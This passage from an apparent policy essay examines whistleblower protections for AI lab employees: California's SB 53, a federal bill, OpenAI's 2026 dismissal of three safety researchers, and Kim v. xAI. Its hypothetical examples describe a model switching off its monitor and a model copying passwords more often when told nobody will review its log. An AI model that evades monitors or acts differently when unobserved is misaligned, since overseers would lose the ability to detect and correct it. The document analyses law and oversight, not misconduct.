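A supervisor can act fastest, but may be the person who approved the deployment. SB 53 also protects a report to a colleague who has authority to investigate or correct the problem, but only if that colleague is one of the risk-management staff the act covers, so a company lawyer may not qualify. Section 1102.5 should protect the tester if she reports a violation to that lawyer, but if she reports a danger that breaks no law, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 clearly protects her.

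To use the anonymous channel, an employee needs only to believe in good faith that her information points to a catastrophic risk or a violation, a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for a report to the Attorney General. The company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done. If she accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to show that person her report. OpenAI already had internal channels in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company answered the open letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee.

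Neither list names the board, although the directors can overrule everyone else in the company. An employee could argue, probably correctly, that a director has authority over her, but she might not want to rely on that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, had earlier sent the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes him as saying that he got "an official HR warning" for it. If his account is accurate, he got into trouble for taking a security concern to the board, without telling anyone outside the company.

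The federal bill is clearer than SB 53 about disclosures to Congress. A member of Congress might count as the "federal authority" that SB 53 mentions, but SB 53 does not say so. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body that is holding an inquiry, if they are reporting a violation. Congress can draw far more attention to a problem than a state office can. But an individual member can only ask a company for answers, and an employee who hands over documents has little control over what the member does with them.

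Bullock and Arnold read the federal bill as not covering disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. There is good reason to be cautious about the press, because a law cannot specify in advance which publishers will handle a document carefully, and publication can't be undone. But the reporting on ignored security warnings at OpenAI relied on employees who showed messages to journalists, and without them the public would probably know much less about the attack on Hugging Face.

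One compromise is to protect public disclosure as a last resort. The open letter of 2024 proposed that employees should be free to go public until they had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Once that process existed, they should use it first. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public if an official report has brought no appropriate action in time, or if they have good reason to think that the danger is imminent or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

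Such a rule would work better for AI if it also distinguished between kinds of material. If an employee reports that a model switched off its monitor in 3 of 100 runs and that the company kept using the model, the public can judge that report without seeing the exact command. A law could protect an employee who made the report public as a last resort and still let the company sue someone who published weights or a protocol for making a virus.

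### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that day its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, which is the fullest public account of that investigation. In September an article described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then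 asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats used disappearing messages, which delete themselves after a set time. The company suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

A week after the dismissals, the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, which also described their work. Korbak and colleagues deny that they were the source of the article and say they don't know who was. They add that they had no reason to leak, because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. Their individual accounts differ a good deal.

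Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during that time, and he made every effort to follow them as they then stood. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR and gave him no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

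Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang's account involves only insiders. She had been given access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

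OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It repeated that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and called this a breach of trust, but it did not say what they had done.

Several basic facts are missing from the public accounts:

- what information each of them allegedly mishandled, and which policy covered it
- whether any of it left the company, and who received it
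- whether OpenAI found out who had leaked the details of Astra
- whether it had the same reason for dismissing all three

The reports disagree about the recipient. Korbak's account concerns METR, Free Press Journal names Greenblatt, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) mentions an unnamed safety organisation. There were also rumours that somebody had shared a board-level memo. The researchers say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

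Both sides may be describing some of the same conduct. A document without its sensitive details can still be confidential under a broad policy, and an employee can honestly believe she has permission that the company thinks it never gave. The disappearing messages don't show which side is right. People who work on security often use them out of habit, but once the messages are gone, the company can't check what the employee told an outsider, and the employee loses evidence that might have cleared her.

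Members of Congress have since asked for the missing facts. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, including Representative Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November, but the members could not force OpenAI to answer without a committee's subpoena.

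### The company's side

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article for Fortune by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, is the most critical published account. The three are interested parties, since by their own description they have worked inside a leading AI company and help whistleblowers. They note that on 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. They conclude that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so.

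The contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but the argument assumes that the three shared only what the company had agreed to share. A company can promise evaluators wide access and still insist on deciding who grants it and how. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, let the company remove non-public information from the report. If individual employees passed on whatever they thought useful, that term would have little effect, and other companies might be less willing to invite investigators.

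OpenAI also had reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal reports that a few weeks earlier police had arrested one of the company's engineers, who allegedly bugged a room where executives met. Model designs are very valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and no company could ignore an article that appeared to reveal one. The researchers themselves thought the article did harm. An employer may also reasonably dismiss someone for handling secrets carelessly, even if nothing leaks.

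Secrecy can also help safety work. Staff write more frankly about a model's failures if they don't expect their messages to reach the press. The transcripts in a safety investigation may contain users' private data or methods of attack. And if a company publicly explained which secret an employee had mishandled, it might have to reveal the secret.

These are strong arguments for having rules, but they don't justify leaving the rules or the accusation unclear. OpenAI could have told the three privately what it believed they had done and let an independent lawyer read the evidence. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 involved a similar disagreement. OpenAI accused him of a leak, but he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. After two such disputes, staff have good reason to want written rules.

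### Whether it was whistleblowing

The lawmakers' letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", but their own accounts fit that description less well. Korbak says he was doing an assigned job with investigators whom OpenAI had invited. Balesni describes negotiations that senior people supported, and Wang describes an accident with e-mail. None of them says they were reporting wrongdoing to METR or Redwood Research. The three employees' own letter does raise safety concerns, but it came after the dismissals and so cannot have caused them.

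They might still have made protected disclosures inside the company. According to Free Press Journal, they had campaigned internally to keep the workings of AI systems open to outside scrutiny. If one of them told a manager that a less readable model posed a catastrophic risk, and had reasonable cause to think so, SB 53 could protect that disclosure. It would then matter whether OpenAI dismissed the person for the internal warning or for the external contact, and no public information establishes which.

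Contacting an outside evaluator has much weaker protection. SB 53's list of recipients does not include evaluators, even those the company has brought in. Suppose that during the METR investigation Korbak had noticed a catastrophic risk that OpenAI had overlooked. The act would protect him if he told the Attorney General, whose staff may not be able to interpret a transcript, but not if he told the METR investigators who were already reading the transcripts.

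Legislators could close this gap without adding every watchdog group to the list. They could add evaluators that have a written agreement with the developer, at least for information within the scope of the evaluation. These evaluators would normally already have a duty of confidentiality, so the risk to trade secrets would be small. Evaluators mostly lack protection when they themselves report a developer, but that is a separate issue.

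Companies can set disclosure rules without waiting for legislation. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. A page or two could list who may speak to each evaluator, what kinds of material need approval, and which messaging system to use. Employees could then prove that they had followed the rules, and a company that dismissed someone for breaking them could identify the rule broken.

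## Expertise, reasonable belief and proof of retaliation

Suppose the tester has reported the shutdowns only to people the law names as recipients, and the company dismisses her a month later. To win a retaliation case, she must prove that she had good grounds for what she reported, that the law covers someone in her position, and that the report contributed to her dismissal. Being a specialist makes some of these points easier to prove and others harder.

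### What an expert can reasonably believe

Most American whistleblower laws use some version of SOX's two-part test, which is based on what the employee believed and whether a reasonable person with her training and knowledge could have believed it too. Much of the detail comes from SOX cases.

In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), two employees at a drug-trial company said that colleagues had falsified trial data. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in such cases, let their complaints go ahead. It held that an employee does not have to prove that fraud occurred, and dropped an older requirement that the employee's report relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed kinds of fraud.

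*Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008) is less encouraging for specialists. One employee in the case, a certified public accountant, thought her company's internal financial statements broke SEC accounting rules. A federal appeals court judged her belief by the standard of an accounting expert, who should have known that the rules did not apply to statements the company never filed. A clerk with the same suspicion might have had a better chance of showing that the belief was reasonable.

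An expert can also be right about the technical facts and still lose a retaliation case. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a fire-safety engineer complained that a colleague was approving designs without proper review. He lost because his theory that this amounted to fraud on shareholders was too far-fetched. An employee at an AI company runs the same risk if she understands the model well but has an implausible theory of which law was broken.

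The tester's experience mostly helps her when she describes what happened. She has watched hundreds of such runs, so a judge will take her seriously when she says a shutdown was not a glitch. But the company's lawyer can ask why somebody with her experience relied on 100 runs and did not check whether the monitor was idle. A colleague from customer service who saw the same shutdown would not face those questions. The tester's best answer may be that she asked for another 1,000 runs and her manager refused, so she should make that request in writing.

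*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises employers, warns that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but not know the company's wider priorities and constraints. That is often true, but it doesn't defeat a claim, because the legal test uses the facts the employee had. If the tester had never heard of the second monitor, her belief could still be reasonable. If her manager had told her about it, she would need to explain why it did not reassure her. Debevoise recommends that companies explain the context to people who complain, which is good advice for both sides as long as the explanation is true.

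The requirement of honest belief can hurt researchers because they tend to hedge. A researcher who writes "this is probably noise, but someone should look" is showing ordinary scientific caution, but a company's lawyer could present the message as proof that she never believed in the danger. She would do better to write down how likely she thinks the danger is and why that is enough to act on.

### Two readings of one evaluation

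Suppose Ana and Ben are equally experienced safety researchers at the same company. They give a model 200 office jobs that involve passwords. For 100 of the jobs, they tell the model that a person will review its log, and for the other 100 they tell it that nobody will. The model copies a password out of its workspace in 1 of the jobs where it was told to expect a review and in 6 of the others.

Ana concludes that the model behaves worse when it expects nobody to look. In four of the six transcripts, the model mentions the lack of review in its written reasoning just before it copies the password. The company is about to give the model access to an electric utility's network, and Ana reports a catastrophic risk.

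Ben thinks the test is too weak to support this. If review made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 12% of the time. He has also noticed that only the instructions about review included a reminder of the password policy, so the reminder may have caused the gap rather than the review.

Ben's objections are good, and most researchers would want to correct the instructions and run the test again. But a court would ask whether a reasonable researcher could read the results as Ana does, and would not have to decide whether she or Ben is right. The four transcripts make her reading plausible.

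Ana probably doesn't need a statistically significant result either. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy argued that it didn't have to tell investors about users' reports of losing their sense of smell, because the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule, noting that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. The case was about disclosure to investors, but the reasoning suits a whistleblower who has to decide before anyone can run a larger test.

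Her position would be worse if Ben had pointed out the missing reminder before she reported and she had no answer. If she had repeated the test with corrected instructions, seen the gap disappear, and reported only the first result, it would be hard to argue that she honestly believed what she reported. She should include Ben's objections in her report. They make the report slightly less alarming, but the company can't then accuse her of hiding them.

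### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 uses two standards of belief. An employee needs only good faith to use a large developer's anonymous channel, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI points out that someone who uses the channel properly may therefore have no claim under the act if the company identifies and punishes her.

Suppose the tester has only a hunch, from reading transcripts, that the model is close to evading every monitor the company uses. She is allowed to report it through the channel, but suppose she does and her manager guesses that the report is hers. If the company fires her and a court finds that her hunch was not reasonable cause, SB 53 does not help her.

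Reasonable cause is not a very demanding standard, and a specialist who can attach three or four telling examples may well meet it. But she has to decide whether to report before any court has told her that she does. The argument for requiring reasonable cause, rather than only good faith, is that without it an employee who expected to lose her job could protect herself with a groundless report. That concern is fair when a report can set off a government investigation, but much weaker for an internal channel, which exists partly so that the company can sort weak concerns from strong ones. California could protect every good-faith report made through an internal channel, and companies could promise the same in their own policies now.

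### Who the law covers

To report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, an employee must also be a "covered employee", which SB 53 defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so the definition could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, which may be a large share of an AI company's staff. Read narrowly, it covers only the safety team, or only the members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the act probably covers most people whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide.

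The limit has a sensible purpose, since the people responsible for these risks are usually best placed to judge them, but it fits badly with how companies divide the work. The engineer who knows which computers the second monitor runs on may be on an infrastructure team, and without her the Attorney General might never learn that the monitor is off.

An employee may be able to find out which reading her employer uses. According to FindLaw's text of the act, a company that gives the yearly notice of rights in writing must make sure that its covered employees acknowledge the notice. Someone who has received that notice has good evidence that the company considered her covered, though a company that puts up a poster instead leaves no such evidence.

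| Person | Reports a violation in California | Reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, under SB 53 | Position under the federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the safety team | Protected | Protected, on most readings | Covered |
| Security engineer | Protected | Only on the broad reading | Covered |
| Engineer on a product team | Protected | Probably not protected | Covered |
| Independent contractor | Not protected, unless legally an employee | Not protected, unless legally a covered employee | Covered |
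| Employee of an outside evaluator | Not protected against the developer | Not protected against the developer | Probably not covered |

Contractors often do the most relevant work. LawAI notes that leading companies rely on them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). A contractor who works full time for one company over a long period could argue that she is an employee. California law helps her, because it generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

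Outside evaluators are in a weaker position. Gitau and colleagues observe that these evaluators often test a model under an unpaid partnership between their organisation and the developer. They might see that the developer has published only the favourable results, or designed a test so that it was likely to understate what the model can do. But because they work for somebody else, the federal bill, on a plain reading, would not protect them against the developer. The developer may not need to threaten anyone's job, since it can cut off the organisation's access to its models.

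Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They compare the problem with the early years of SOX, when officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

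There is a case for treating evaluators differently from employees. A company can have good reasons to change evaluators, such as cost or poor work, and it might invite fewer evaluators if ending any partnership could lead to a lawsuit. The written agreement that Gitau and colleagues require would at least limit the number of possible claimants. Congress could also limit what they can claim, for example by allowing compensation for lost work without forcing the developer to renew the partnership.

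Employees on work visas have the same rights as their colleagues but much more to lose. Someone on an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country, while a court case can take years. Gitau and colleagues would therefore treat the withdrawal of a visa petition in response to a report as retaliation. An employee who made a credible case that this had happened, supported by documents, could stay and work for up to two years, and longer if her complaint was still pending. The proposal presumably asks for documents because some people might file a weak complaint in order to stay.

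### Proving why the company acted

A company rarely writes down that it is dismissing someone for a report, so whistleblower laws make retaliation easier to prove. Under SB 53, the employee must first prove, only on the balance of probabilities, that her protected activity was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. The federal bill and section 1102.5 divide the burden in a similar way.

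The California Supreme Court explained the rule in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). A paint salesman said that his supervisor had told him to mix unpopular colours wrongly so that PPG would not have to buy the tins back from the store. He reported this, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A lower court had required him to prove that this reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to, because a company can have a genuine complaint about someone's work and still dismiss them partly because of their report. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that SOX does not require proof of retaliatory intent.

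Even so, safety staff face a particular difficulty because raising risks is their job. Section 1102.5 expressly protects reports that employees make as part of their duties. In *Killgore v. SpecPro* (2022), a federal appeals court applied this to an environmental consultant who objected that his supervisor's instructions for an assessment were unlawful. SB 53 has no such provision, but the employees it covers are by definition people whose job is to handle these risks, so the act would protect little if a court excluded their routine reports.

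Causation is harder to prove. Suppose ten testers each write a memo about some risk every month. If the company dismisses one of them, she will have reported something in the weeks before, but so will the nine who kept their jobs. California has a rule, SB 497, that presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected activity, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy it. These ten testers would always be within the 90 days. The company could still dismiss them, because it can rebut the presumption, but the timing would be very weak evidence of the reason.

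A dismissed tester therefore needs to identify what was different about her last report. She may have sent it to the legal department after her manager told her to drop the matter, or it may have been her first report that could have delayed a release.

AI developers often reorganise and abandon projects, which gives a company another explanation for closing a team after one of its members makes a report. A team that studies monitoring may be closed because its findings were unwelcome or because the next model needs different work. The date of the decision therefore matters a great deal. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court found no sign of retaliation in a transfer that the employer had been considering before it learned of the employee's lawsuit. Similarly, if minutes from May show that a company planned to close the team, a report in June probably did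 not cause the closure, but the company has more to explain if the plan first appears the week after the report.

A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows how little outsiders can tell without such records. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety, and the company dismissed her within weeks of her objections. The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination* reports that OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, the company said the decision was unrelated to any issue she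 had raised.

Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove this was retaliation. They are right, but the same lack of evidence means outsiders can't conclude that it was. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after she objected to the product, who made the decision, and how OpenAI has treated other people accused of the same thing. She would also need to have made a protected disclosure. Under section 1102.5, opposing a lawful product doesn't qualify, but warning that it would break laws protecting children could.

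### Unvested equity

AI employees receive much of their pay in equity that vests over several years. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity. Employees who leave usually lose their unvested equity.

Whistleblower laws mostly measure losses in back pay, the wages an employee would have earned. Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $280,000 and also has shares due to vest over the next two years. The shares were worth $560,000 when the company granted them and have since tripled to $1.68 million. The company dismisses her illegally, and she loses $70,000 in salary before finding an equally paid job three months later. The federal bill doubles back pay, so she would get $140,000, about a twelfth of the value of the shares. Her new employer will probably grant her shares too, but at their current price,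 so she will not recover the growth.

A court might also award her the value of her unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as thin and contested, and they cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages, though the employee could still claim their value under his contract. They want the bill to say that back pay includes equity. This would help senior staff most, since they tend to know more and have more unvested shares. Valuing shares in a private company is somewhat speculative, but courts already do it in divorces and contract disputes.

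Under SB 53, a covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order while her case is pending, which could let her keep her job and continue vesting shares. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still dismiss her for unrelated misconduct.

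Fines currently add little deterrence. California's civil penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine of 1% of worldwide revenue under the federal bill, which would be $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible.

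### Kim v. X.AI Corp.

Devin Kim, the engineer whose lawsuit against xAI came up at the start, joined the company in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He built tools that its staff used to collect training data and to evaluate models. Most of what is public about his dismissal comes from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his own lawyers wrote. It gives the following sequence:

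- In December 2024, xAI promoted Kim, and he began complaining to his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, that safety had too few resources.
- In January and July 2025, he warned colleagues that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons.
- In June, he started a study of Grok's political and racial bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser.
- In July, after Grok had praised Hitler in public, he moved full time to the safety team.
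- In August, he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination by the model. Ba received a copy.
- On Friday 12 September, he updated Elon Musk on the project.
- On Monday 15 September, Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim had planned to present his findings to the company's leaders that week.

Kim first has to show that he reasonably suspected a violation of law, and some of the laws he names support this better than others. The federal statute on weapons instructions applies to someone who knows that the recipient intends a violent crime, and a chatbot's maker will rarely know that about a particular user. The California AI provision he cites, that nobody "should be discriminated against", reads more like a principle than a rule a company can break. Consumer law supports him better. He says xAI presented Grok as safe and unbiased,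 and his own measurements suggested otherwise. He also sent the report to the legal department, which suggests that he saw a legal problem at the time.

The dismissal came three days after the meeting with Musk, which suggests a causal link, particularly since Musk had reportedly questioned in that meeting whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. According to the complaint, Hendrycks also said that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal when the two argued about it that night. Courts often treat shifting reasons as a sign that the real one is different. However, Hendrycks is not a neutral witness, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which Claims Journal reports named Kim its president shortly before Kim sued.

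xAI could answer that Kim had complained for nine months without punishment, and that it had even let him work on safety full time. It could also say that the project really was going badly. "Not working out" might describe poor research or unwelcome results, and a jury would need the drafts, the data and Ba's messages to tell which. Later events won't settle it. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) recalls the worldwide uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others, and Kim's lawyers say this proved his concerns right. It does make his general worry about safeguards look sound, but it has little bearing on why Ba dismissed him months earlier.

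Kim also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. Even if that were the main reason, it would not necessarily help the company, because avoiding a promised payment is hardly a legitimate reason for dismissal. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, so the shares may account for much of what he lost.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment when Kim sued on 9 June 2026. Press coverage up to early December mentions no detailed reply, settlement or ruling.

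None of his five claims relies on SB 53, because the governor signed it two weeks after the dismissal and it took effect in January 2026. Had the law been in force, he would probably have been a covered employee as a full-time member of the safety team, and his warnings about biological weapons could have met the definition of a catastrophic risk. His report on racial bias, the project he was working on when Ba dismissed him, would not have met it.
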